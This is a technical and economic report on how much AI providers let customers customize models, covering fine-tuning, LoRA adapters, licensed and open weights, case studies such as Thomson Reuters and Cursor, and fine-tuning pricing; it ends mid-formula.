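# Market incentives and how much customization AI providers permit

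## What can a customer change in an AI model?

Companies that sell access to AI models decide how much their customers may change them. Almost every provider lets customers write instructions for the model. Some let customers train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), and a few release the model as a file that anyone can download and change. In 2026, two of the largest providers changed these permissions in opposite directions. In May, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which any paying customer could use without individual approval. In November, Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, offered companies a licence to modify its own MAI models, as Dobler (2026) reported in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*.

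In an earlier announcement, OpenAI said that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service. The techniques are also much the same at both companies, so the explanation probably lies in what each company stands to gain or lose by offering them. Understanding those incentives requires knowing what a customer changes and what the provider gives up by allowing it.

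### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. A model that writes good German and one that writes gibberish can have the same structure and differ only in their weights.

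Training sets the model's weights. The training program takes a stretch of real text, checks what probability the model gave to the word that came next, and calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made that word more probable. It then adjusts every weight a little in that direction, replacing each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L (the loss) measures the error and η is a small step size. Repeating this an enormous number of times over a large part of the written record produces a base model.

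Inference is the use of a finished model, and it does not change the model's weights. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, a guide for software developers, describes asking a model to summarize a customer-support ticket as inference, and training it further on reviewed tickets as fine-tuning. During ordinary inference, all customers of a closed model (one whose weights stay with the provider) share the same weights, however different their requests.

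### The ladder of customization

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort incoming claims. Several thousand emails and forms arrive each week, and each has to go to one of twelve queues, such as burst pipes, storm damage, theft, liability or suspected fraud. Sorting tasks like this are common. Alaska Airlines, for example, tuned a Microsoft model to classify aircraft reports. Microsoft says the tuned version reached 91% accuracy and beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at a fraction of the cost.

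The insurer would start with instructions. It writes a page that names and defines the twelve queues, perhaps with a few sample claims, and its software sends that page with every request. Writing the page takes an afternoon, and the insurer can correct it the next morning. Microsoft's guide recommends trying an existing model this way first and skipping training if the results are good enough. Instructions work less well for cases that nobody thought to write down. A page that tries to cover them all grows long, and the software has to send all of it with every claim.

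The next option is retrieval, in which the insurer puts its policy wordings and past decisions in a searchable store. When a claim arrives, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the request, so the model can work from the clause on escaping water in that customer's policy. Retrieval leaves the provider's weights unchanged, and if the wording changes, the insurer replaces a document.

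With supervised fine-tuning the weights change for the first time. The insurer collects, say, 5,000 old claims, each with the queue that an experienced handler chose for it. The training program then does what it did for the base model, except that only the handler's answer counts towards the loss:

L = −Σ log p(answer | claim)

The sum runs over the examples, and p is the probability the model gives to the handler's answer. Each training step raises that probability a little. The insurer gains judgement it never managed to put into rules. If its handlers have always sent "water came through the ceiling from the flat above" to liability rather than burst pipes, the tuned model will tend to do the same without any instruction about ceilings. It will also copy the handlers' mistakes.

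Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model by scoring its attempts, so the customer doesn't need to supply example answers. The insurer writes a grader, the model sorts the same claim several times, and the grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Windows Report's *Microsoft adds RFT & SFT support in Azure AI Foundry* lists custom rules among the uses Microsoft recommends for this method. Microsoft's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes a newer version that trains on whole workflows. The model practises on the steps and decisions of a company's real work in private "training gyms".

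The grader's scores need careful thought because they amount to company policy. For example, an insurer might train a model to choose between paying a claim quickly and sending it to investigators. The grader gives 1 point for a correct choice, 0 for investigating an honest claim and −5 for paying a fraudulent one. If p is the chance that the claim is fraudulent, quick payment scores an average of (1 − p) − 5p, or 1 − 6p, and investigation scores p. These are equal at p = 1/7, so a model trained to maximize this score will send investigators every claim with more than about a 14% chance of fraud. If the grader gave 0 for paying a fraudulent claim, the threshold would be 50%. An insurer that chooses −5 without much thought may overload its investigators with honest claims.

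Continued pretraining uses raw text with no answers attached. AWS's *Customize models in Amazon Bedrock with your own data* distinguishes it from fine-tuning, which uses labelled rather than unlabelled data. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for running AI models.) Our insurer might feed in thirty years of loss adjusters' reports, and the model would go on predicting next words as it did in its original training. It would pick up the trade's abbreviations and the usual structure of a claim file, but it would not learn the twelve queues, so the insurer would normally follow up with supervised fine-tuning.

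OpenAI has distinguished several of these levels of customization by what they change. Retrieval extends a model's knowledge, fine-tuning changes its behaviour, and a custom-trained model adds the knowledge of a field. This is a useful first guide, but the categories overlap. For example, fine-tuning a model on 5,000 claims will also teach it some facts about claims.

### How an adapter works

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a second model as large as the original. The usual shortcut is to train an adapter, a small number of new weights added alongside the original ones, which stay unchanged. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

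Consider a single weight matrix W, a square table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and a large model contains many such tables. When the calculation reaches this one, part of the insurer's claim has become a list x of 4,096 numbers, and the model computes Wx, another list of the same length. The adapter adds a side path. A matrix A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, squeezes x down to 16 numbers. A matrix B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, spreads those 16 back out to 4,096. The layer's output is now

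y = Wx + BAx

(in practice with a fixed scaling factor on the second term). Training changes A and B but not W. B usually starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the base model at first and moves away from it step by step.

A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, about 0.8% as many as W. Their product, BA, is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, so in principle it can affect every entry of W. But because the adapter's rank is 16, it can push the output in only 16 independent directions. That is probably enough for twelve queues. Teaching a model a whole new field might require full fine-tuning or a higher rank, which increases the adapter's size proportionally (rank 32 means 262,144 numbers).

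Storage shrinks in the same ratio. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about a quarter of a megabyte. This lets a provider keep one copy of the base model running and attach the insurer's adapter when the insurer's claims come in, then a bank's adapter for the bank. But an adapter works only with the exact weights it was trained with, so the insurer cannot carry it over to next year's model.

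### Closed, licensed and open weights

At every level of customization described so far, the provider can keep the weights on its own machines. The insurer sends in its examples and gets back the name of a tuned model that it can send claims to. The two highest levels change who holds the weights.

Licensed weights are the newer arrangement, in which the customer may modify the weights under contract but the provider restricts where they run. According to Dobler, the weights in Microsoft's version, MAI Licensed Weights, can run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, describes the customized model as running in the customer's own Azure while the weights remain unpublished. The insurer could run its model in the same cloud account as its claims data, but not in Amazon's cloud or on its own hardware.

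With an open-weight model, a customer can download the file, change it within the terms of the licence and run it anywhere, and no provider can later switch that copy off. But the customer must find or rent the machines and people to do this. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, sells training as a service through Tinker, which offers open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer keeps its data and writes its own training program, which calls on four functions that generate text from the model, compute how the weights should change, apply that change and save the result. These functions are enough to build supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning, including variants that no provider offers ready-made.

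Microsoft's *AI on Azure* states, "Training a model and serving it are separate jobs." Open weights let a customer give the two jobs to different companies. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* covers the case where a customer tunes a model elsewhere and brings the finished weights to Bedrock to run. A provider that never releases its weights keeps both jobs and the income from them.

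Holding a model's weights is separate from choosing how to customize it, so picturing the options as a ladder is slightly misleading at the top. An insurer that has downloaded an open-weight model still has to choose between training it on examples and training it with a grader that scores its outputs, and it may decide that a page of instructions is enough.

### Five dimensions of access

Access to customization has five dimensions: which models a customer may change, by which methods, which customers may do it, what data they may use, and who holds the resulting weights. A provider can loosen or tighten each one separately, so it means little to call one provider simply more open than another.

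Which models a provider lets customers fine-tune can matter more than whether it offers fine-tuning at all. In July 2026 AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several of Amazon's own Nova models and Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3, but only one Claude model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Bedrock therefore allowed fine-tuning of Claude, but not of any Claude model worth choosing that summer. Fine-tuning methods also vary, from a form that accepts only labelled examples to Tinker's four functions.

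Providers can restrict customization based on a customer's history. When OpenAI closed fine-tuning, it first shut out organizations that had never tuned a model, then those that had stopped using their tuned models. Access can also depend on a customer's relationship with the seller. Microsoft says that licensed weights will at first be available only through engagements with its Frontier Company. The data dimension covers what a provider allows in a training file and what happens to the file afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers' content remains theirs and that the company never trains on it. An insurer holding medical reports may be unable to use fine-tuning without such a promise.

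A single decision can loosen one kind of access while keeping another restricted. Microsoft's licensed weights give customers an unusual degree of custody over the model, but an insurer can't get them just by signing up with a credit card. In February 2026, Microsoft extended support for fine-tuning two older OpenAI models on its own platform, but only for customers who already had access to it (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

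### Why providers treat training differently from prompting

An insurer can use either instructions or fine-tuning to send claims to the right queue, but the two differ for the provider, first of all in how much testing they require. Before a release, the provider tests one set of weights, checking how often the model gives wrong answers and whether it refuses to help with a crime. Every customer's instructions run on those same weights. Instructions can still bring out bad behaviour, but the provider can look for the weakness once and fix it for everyone. A fine-tuned model has weights (or an adapter) that those tests never covered. Training on insurance claims may weaken the model's refusals, and the provider can find out only by testing again, for each customer and after each training run.

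Tuning also creates more upkeep for the provider than written instructions do. Customers maintain their own instructions and can usually move them to a new model with some rewriting. A tuned version is an extra product that the provider has to store, load and keep compatible with its servers, perhaps for a single buyer, and it depends on an old base model that the provider may want to retire. OpenAI shuts down tuned versions together with their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 23 October 2026 as the date for removing tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, among others, and recommended newer base models in their place. Those models lack the customer's tuning, so an insurer with a tuned GPT-4 would have to train another model, if it could find one open to training, and check the new version against its old claims, or go back to writing instructions. If it had tuned an open-weight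 model, it could have kept the old version running for as long as it was willing to maintain it.

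## What do customers gain from training a model on their own data?

A tuned model needs more upkeep than a page of instructions, so a customer needs a good reason to train one. Companies that have done it usually give some mix of four reasons: accuracy on a narrow task, lower running cost and delay, control over when the model changes, and keeping their know-how from a supplier that might compete with them. A provider's fine-tuning service can improve accuracy and cut cost and delay, but it does much less to give customers control or protect their know-how, because the provider keeps the weights.

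### Accuracy on narrow tasks

When Anthropic opened Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning in 2024, it published its own test, in which it had trained the model to identify insults, threats and explicit content in internet forum comments. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, so errors fell from about one comment in five to one in 250. Anthropic chose this example to advertise its service, and the task suits fine-tuning unusually well because the categories are fixed and labelled examples are easy to collect.

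Other companies' work depends on material that public training data doesn't cover. C3 AI, which sells software to large companies, has its own such framework, the Type System. According to company figures relayed in Lorica (2026), *What I learned from companies training their own models*, models using retrieval alone passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding tests. With agents and tools, which let a model work in several steps and look things up as it goes, the strongest general models passed about 60%, but a response took around two minutes. C3 AI now trains open-weight models to do this work and calls the result Narwhal. Both pass rates are for alternatives to training, so they don't show how much training added.

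Google has run a much better test. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Gemini trained on roughly a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of the company's internal code, code reviews, bug fixes and documentation. The team updated all the weights because it judged a LoRA adapter too small to absorb that much material. In a comparison across 29,000 Google developers, the tuned model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn of conversation than ordinary Gemini, and about 17% more of its code survived. These are Google's own figures too, but the developers were doing real work and did not know which model they had.

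Kini and colleagues made no numerical comparison with retrieval, so a company can't learn from their trial whether a good search tool over the same documents would have done as well. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) tested both approaches on code completion in private company repositories. Customized models improved in the vast majority of 24 combinations, some by a lot, but the models that relied on retrieval consistently failed to keep their completions short. The evidence for a wider range of tasks is mostly hearsay. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* mentions gains of 10 to 30 percentage points on well-defined tasks, based on examples practitioners described to its author.

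### Running cost and delay

Training can make a model cheaper to use because the model no longer needs long instructions, or because a small tuned model can replace a large general one. Providers usually charge by the token, and in Anthropic's comment-sorting test, the tuned model used 85% fewer tokens per query. Shorter requests are also quicker.

How much this matters depends on volume. Suppose a customer will handle n cases before it has to train again, saves s in running costs on each, and reduces its error rate by d, where each error costs v. Training is worthwhile if

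n(s + dv) > F

where F is the cost of preparing the data, training the model and testing it. Take the insurer from the previous section, and say it handles 200,000 claims a year. If tuning saves half a cent per claim, it saves $1,000 a year in running costs. If tuning also cuts misdirected claims from 8% to 4%, and each one wastes $10 of a handler's time, that is worth another $80,000. This insurer should care about accuracy and hardly look at the computing bill. A service with a billion requests a year would save $5 million from the same half a cent.

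Many companies seem to be closer to the insurer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 AI agents in commercial use or pilot projects. Teams reported that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work, and they used the most capable model they could get. One exception was a team with a very high volume of infrastructure maintenance work, which tuned an open model on chips its company already owned.

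Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is a high-volume example. It built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large body of code. It then used reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real sessions in its editor, with the same tools. This training rewarded the model for good code and penalized it for taking too long over easy requests. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 scores 61.3% on CursorBench, an internal test drawn from the company's engineering work, compared with 36.0% for the original Kimi K2.5 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor says Composer 2 costs much less to run than models of similar accuracy.

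The gain looks smaller on public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug-fixing tasks, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's test and 73.0% in Moonshot's. Much of the benefit of Cursor's training was therefore probably a closer fit to its own users' work. That is a sensible goal, though outsiders can't easily check gains measured on an internal test. The results for Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained the same way, offer some independent support. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on both cost and time per task.

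### Control, and the risk of a rival supplier

A company that builds on someone else's model has to accept the supplier's timetable for replacing it. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become so closely adapted to one model's behavior that switching to a newer, more capable model can break a working product. One team had to keep old models running alongside the new ones for this reason. Fine-tuning a closed model ties the customer even more closely to the supplier's timetable, so a customer that wants to control when it changes models needs weights it can keep running.

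A company with a model like Composer also has something to offer its users if a supplier leaves, and it can negotiate from a better position. Cursor came close to losing OpenAI, one of its main suppliers, after being bought by SpaceX, which owns the Grok models and so competes with OpenAI. The purchase was completed on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI said it would stop supplying the editor on 12 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI let the deadline slip and then, on 2 December, agreed to continue, with stronger protections around how its models' outputs can be used. Most customers worry instead that a supplier will move into their market, but having their own model helps them in the same way.

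Customers can rely partly on contracts to keep their know-how from a supplier. Anthropic promised in a 2024 announcement that training data would stay inside the customer's own Amazon cloud environment. But such a promise does not settle who owns the resulting model, and ownership was a large part of why Thomson Reuters built its own.

### Thomson Reuters: from tuning Claude to owning a model

Thomson Reuters sells legal and tax information, including the Westlaw database of case law. In July 2024, Anthropic named it as an early customer for fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku. Joel Hron, then head of AI at Thomson Reuters, said he expected measurable improvements and faster answers. The announcement included no results.

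Thomson Reuters was already working on an alternative. In August 2024 it bought Safe Sign Technologies, a start-up founded by lawyers and AI researchers, and the next month Thomson Reuters (2024) described how it was training its own language models on Amazon's machines. It therefore seems unlikely that the company turned to its own models because Claude had disappointed it. Lorica reports that the company first tried commercial models and simple LoRA tuning, and that the tuned models got better at the tasks they were trained for and worse at others.

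In *How we built Thomson*, an insider's account, Safe Sign founder Kardos-Nyheim (2026) writes that customers were asking Thomson Reuters how dependent it was making itself on another company's architecture and pricing, and what it would do if no supplier planned to build the capability it most needed. Hron also cited cost. In The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, he compares using another company's model to renting a house, where the tenant has a roof but builds no equity.

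The company launched its model, Thomson, on 24 August 2026. The technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team built it from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London first retrained the model's values, with particular attention to political neutrality. The team then continued pretraining on selected company content, trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, and finished with reinforcement learning in which the model practised legal research with search tools. They updated all the weights throughout.

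The final training run used less than $450,000 worth of computing over three weeks. Thomson Reuters (2026) puts the whole investment at $40 million for people and computing, so the final run was about 1% of the total. Most of the rest went into experiments, infrastructure and research that the company can reuse. Senior lawyers also spent months working full-time on marking schemes for hard research questions, and other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of answers.

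These are some of the scores that Chen and colleagues report, in percent. The last two columns show general models not trained on Thomson Reuters' content.

| Test | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 77.2 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Harvey legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
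| Instruction following | 85.6 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 | 91.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 | 56.0 |

Training clearly improved the base model, but the overall average overstates the improvement in professional skill. The average weights 24 tests equally, and political neutrality alone accounts for about 35% of the 5.5-point gain. Without that test, the gain is 3.7 points. Political neutrality matters to a company that owns a news agency, but a law firm would care more about the five-point gain on legal work.

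Thomson Reuters' best evidence for training on its own data is a legal research test it ran in two versions. With access only to the web, its model, Thomson, trailed the leader among the three models tested. With access to Thomson Reuters' content, it beat both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). Thomson had been trained to use those databases, which seems to explain its advantage. Kardos-Nyheim gives a more favorable comparison, in which citations supported 83% of Thomson's claims, against 65% and 68% for two leading general models. But Thomson could search Westlaw in that comparison while the other models had only the open web, so the result doesn't separate the value of the training from the value of the database.

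So far, Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant for lawyers, mostly reviewing large batches of documents. Hron said that CoCounsel still relied mainly on Claude. Thomson Reuters has also begun to face the question of whether to let customers customize its own model. Law firms have asked about tuning Thomson on their own data, and Hron told LawNext that the company was very open to licensing the model.

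### What tuning can damage, and how quickly it dates

Training a model on one kind of work can erase some of what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Thomson's coding score fell by four points and its score on a robustness test fell from 66.7% to 60.3%, even though its makers monitored other abilities at every stage. Kardos-Nyheim cites research which found that the ability to follow instructions tends to decline most. Thomson's score for that ability rose, so careful training can prevent the damage, but a company with a few thousand examples and no broad set of tests might not notice the damage at all.

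General models also keep improving, which is the best argument against training. Claude Opus 4.8 matched Thomson's legal average without any of Thomson Reuters' private training. GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model than Thomson's base, came within 0.3 points of that average. On these legal tests, a company that skipped the training and adopted GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have got nearly all of Thomson Reuters' improvement over Qwen3.5. The comparison leaves out running costs and skill with the company's own databases, which are two of the main reasons to train. Still, a customer that only wants a higher score may be better off waiting a few months for a newer general model.

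A customer can also train the newer model, but it then has to repeat the work. Thomson Reuters has changed its starting model close to half a dozen times, and C3 AI has been through five generations. Both can reuse their data, tests and training programs, so each later round should cost less than the first. In the formula above, frequent new models reduce n, and they also reduce d because the untuned alternative makes fewer errors. If a new general model halved the accuracy advantage, the insurer's $80,000 a year would fall to $40,000.

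Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that they prompted closed models instead of training a model on their own data because prompts were more likely to keep working after a model upgrade and needed fewer examples than reinforcement learning.

### How many companies fine-tune?

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed between April and November 2025, 14 used models off the shelf, five used supervised fine-tuning, and one used reinforcement learning. The interviews give good evidence about how teams choose, but the researchers found many participants through their own professional networks and warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates for the industry.

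A 2025–2026 practitioner survey, DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs*, found a similar share, with 29% of respondents using fine-tuning, compared with 76% using simple prompts and 71% using retrieval. The results page gives no number of respondents, and these percentages would fit a sample of just 34 people. Both sources cover people who build AI systems for a living, so the share among companies in general must be much lower. In 2026, Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* still called the release of tuned models "a relative trickle" across most enterprises.

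Spending estimates are no more reliable. According to Brainpool AI's *Specialised AI Statistics 2026*, a vendor's compilation, the research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that customers would spend $1.1 billion on specialized language models that year, about 8% of all spending on generative models. That category includes more than the models customers train themselves, so spending on fine-tuning was probably lower.

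Existing demand is uneven. Forrester expects the companies with the largest and most distinctive data to benefit most, and names the insurer Travelers and the legal AI company Harvey among those that have built specialized models. This is a problem for providers of closed models, because the customers with the most to gain from deep customization are often large buyers with skilled staff. These customers are also the best able to customize an open-weight model themselves if a provider offers only light tuning.

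## What does fine-tuning cost the provider, and how is it priced?

If the largest buyers train their own open-weight models, a provider of closed models keeps mostly smaller fine-tuning customers, who each bring in little money. The provider charges them once for the training and again whenever they use the tuned model.

The insurer has 5,000 old claims and receives 200,000 new ones a year. Suppose each claim is 400 tokens long and each answer is 10. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-4.1 for existing tuning customers at $25 per million training tokens, then $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Training on the old claims three times would cost the insurer about $150. Sorting a year's new claims would cost $240 for input and $24 for output.

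Without tuning, the insurer would have to send its page of instructions with every claim. If the page is 2,500 tokens long, the yearly bill is $1,176 at GPT-4.1's standard price of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Tuning therefore costs OpenAI about $900 a year in inference revenue and brings in $150 once. OpenAI's profit falls by less than its revenue because it has far fewer tokens to process, and its discount for repeated text would narrow the gap by lowering the bill without tuning. Even so, the insurer pays less after tuning and needs more attention from OpenAI.

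A service with a billion requests a year, by contrast, would pay OpenAI about $1.3 million a year for tuned inference at the same length per request, and the training fee would be negligible. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o tuning, it gave every organization a million free training tokens a day for about a month, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). The insurer could have trained its whole model for free within a week. Giving away training makes sense if OpenAI makes its money when customers use the tuned models.

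### Tokens, hours, hosting and reservations

The usual training fee for supervised fine-tuning is the number of tokens in the file, times the number of passes, times a price per token. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to tuning in August 2023, its example was a file of 100,000 tokens trained for three passes at $8 per million tokens, which came to $2.40. Microsoft charged by the hour until June 2024, when it replaced its rate of $45 an hour for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same $8 per million tokens (AliciaFrame, 2024, *Pricing Update*). Charging by the token moves the risk of a slow job to the provider, since a customer can count tokens before starting but can't know how long the job will take.

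Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to price this way because the model writes its own attempts, and nobody knows in advance how long they will be. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to train o4-mini, a small reasoning model. A customer that uses another OpenAI model as the grader also pays for that model's tokens.

The hourly fee covers only part of the job. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* describes a job that takes six hours. Checking the data, waiting for a machine, setting up, and running safety tests on the finished model take 30 minutes each. The other four hours are training, for which the customer pays $400. If set-up and the safety tests occupy the same machines as the training, OpenAI earns $400 for five hours of use, or $80 an hour. OpenAI also absorbs the cost of its own failures. In a second example, a job crashes an hour after its last saved version,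 and the customer doesn't pay for that hour.

OpenAI charges more per token to use a fine-tuned model than to use the standard model. Microsoft has mostly charged for hosting. Its customers pay for training, for the tokens they use, and for every hour that a tuned model is available, even if it receives no requests. In January 2025 a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how to pause a charge of $1.70 an hour for an unused tuned GPT-4o (Truong-Jones, *Hosting Costs?*). Microsoft now deletes a deployment after 15 days without a request but keeps the model, and storing a model that isn't deployed is free. It also has a Developer tier for testing, which has no hosting fee but doesn't guarantee availability.

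Large customers can pay for capacity by the month or year. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists yearly reservations for a tuned GPT-4o with a minimum of 50 units of capacity in one region, the same as for the ordinary GPT-4o. This is the closest thing to an annual subscription for a tuned model. It suits the provider because customers pay even for capacity they don't use.

Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines Lab, charges by the token, with separate prices for reading input, generating text and training. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that the price of training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was $0.40 per million tokens in early July 2026 and was due to rise to $0.44 that month. By October, Thinking Machines Lab was announcing price cuts, which it attributed to more efficient software. OpenAI's cheapest listed training, for GPT-4.1 mini,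 costs $5 per million tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish that model's size, so part of the difference may come from a larger model rather than a larger profit. Tinker's customers pay more than they would for the chips alone to avoid running the machines themselves. Huynh, who writes for a company that also sells computing, estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the chips directly.

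### Did OpenAI's premium fall?

OpenAI's price for tuned inference fell from eight times the standard price in 2023 to one and a half times for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though it didn't fall that far for every model. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, with input first. The standard price for GPT-4o is the Azure price listed by nOps, which sells tools for managing cloud costs. The standard price for o4-mini is from VePrompts' *OpenAI*, a price tracker, and the one for GPT-4.1 mini is from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* page.

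| Model and date of tuned price | Tuned | Standard | Ratio | Extra charge on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023 | 12.00 / 16.00 | 1.50 / 2.00 | 8.0 | 14.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 3.00 / 6.00 | 1.00 / 2.00 | 3.0 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.75 / 15.00 | 2.50 / 10.00 | 1.5 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4.1, November 2026 | 3.00 / 12.00 | 2.00 / 8.00 | 1.5 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, November 2026 | 0.80 / 3.20 | 0.40 / 1.60 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
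| o4-mini, September 2026 | 4.00 / 16.00 | 1.10 / 4.40 | 3.6 | 11.60 |

The table is only weak evidence that competition squeezed OpenAI's margin. The biggest cut came within three months of launch, on the same model. In November 2023 OpenAI presented that cut, along with many others, as passing on savings to developers. OpenAI may equally have set the first price high because it didn't yet know how many customers it would get or how well its servers would handle the load.

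After that, the ratio halved, but the extra charge in dollars hardly changed. A million tokens of output from a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $4 more than from the standard version in late 2023, and the difference for GPT-4.1 is still $4. The ratio fell because the standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cost more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The price of training rose from $8 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo to $25 for GPT-4o, and more than two years later it is still $25 for GPT-4.1.

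The price of o4-mini is better evidence about margins. OpenAI charged half as much for inference on tuned models if the customer agreed to share data, $2 and $8 instead of $4 and $16. Inference presumably takes the same computation either way, so the full price must be well above the cost of serving, unless the data was valuable enough to OpenAI to make up for a loss at the lower price. In 2025 few companies sold reinforcement fine-tuning of a strong closed reasoning model, and OpenAI's premium was highest where customers had the fewest alternatives. This is consistent with competition keeping premiums down, but it is only one case.

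The early premium also limited the revenue lost when customers shortened their prompts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that some testers had cut their prompts by up to 90% through fine-tuning. A prompt one-tenth as long costs 80% as much as the original at eight times the standard price, but 15% as much at one and a half times.

### Why a private model costs more to serve

A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and for most chat-sized requests this takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers can save time by batching, which means fetching each weight once and using it for many customers' requests at the same time.

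Suppose a model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and the chip can read 3,200 gigabytes a second. One pass through the weights takes 5 milliseconds and produces one new token for every request in the batch. With a single request, the chip produces 200 tokens a second. With 32 requests, it produces up to 6,400, because the reading takes no longer. If the chip costs $3 an hour, the cost per million tokens is

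$3 ÷ (200 × 3,600 × b ÷ 1,000,000) = $4.17 ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch. One request at a time costs $4.17 per million tokens, and 32 at a time cost 13 cents. (This ignores the cost of reading the prompt and of storing each conversation, and very large batches eventually run into the limits of the arithmetic.)

If those 32 requests come from 32 customers, each with its own fully retrained copy of the model, the chip has to read each copy's weights separately. Together the copies take up 512 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary AI chip holds, so the provider needs several chips or has to keep swapping copies in and out. Each token costs about as much as if its customer were alone, or 32 times what it would cost on the shared model. A customer with heavy traffic can avoid most of this extra cost by filling its own batches, but the insurer has too few requests to do that,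 at about 23 claims an hour.

Adapters recover most of the loss. The chip reads the shared weights W once for the whole batch, then reads each customer's small matrices A and B and adds that customer's correction. The adapter in the earlier example was 1/128 the size of the matrix it modified. If that ratio holds in every layer, 32 different adapters add 32/128, or a quarter, to the amount the chip reads. A pass then takes 6.25 milliseconds instead of 5, and the chip produces 5,120 tokens a second instead of 6,400. The cost rises from 13 cents per million tokens to about 16.

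Real systems lose some of this efficiency. Adapters may differ in rank, and a provider with thousands of customers can't keep every adapter in the chip's fast memory. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps the adapters in the server's main memory and fetches the ones each batch needs. It served thousands of adapters on a single chip, with up to four times the throughput of a version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, that had basic adapter support. The cost of serving many small customers therefore fell sharply in the same year that OpenAI cut its premium from eight to three, and this could explain the cut as well as competition could.

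These savings have been slow to reach customers of the big clouds. Keith Townsend, a consultant who tests AI services, found that the managed services he had evaluated often required dedicated capacity for a tuned model. The CTO Advisor's *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (2026) contrasts them with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and can run a customer's adapter on a shared base model at ordinary token rates. Townsend had not yet tested the service's cost or speed. If it works as described, a small customer with a tuned open-weight model would pay no hosting fee and little or no premium.

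### When is a dedicated model cheaper?

A customer choosing between a premium on every token and an hourly hosting fee needs to know its traffic. If hosting costs H dollars an hour and removes a premium of i dollars per million input tokens and o dollars per million output tokens, the two cost the same at

N = H ÷ (s·i + (1 − s)·o)

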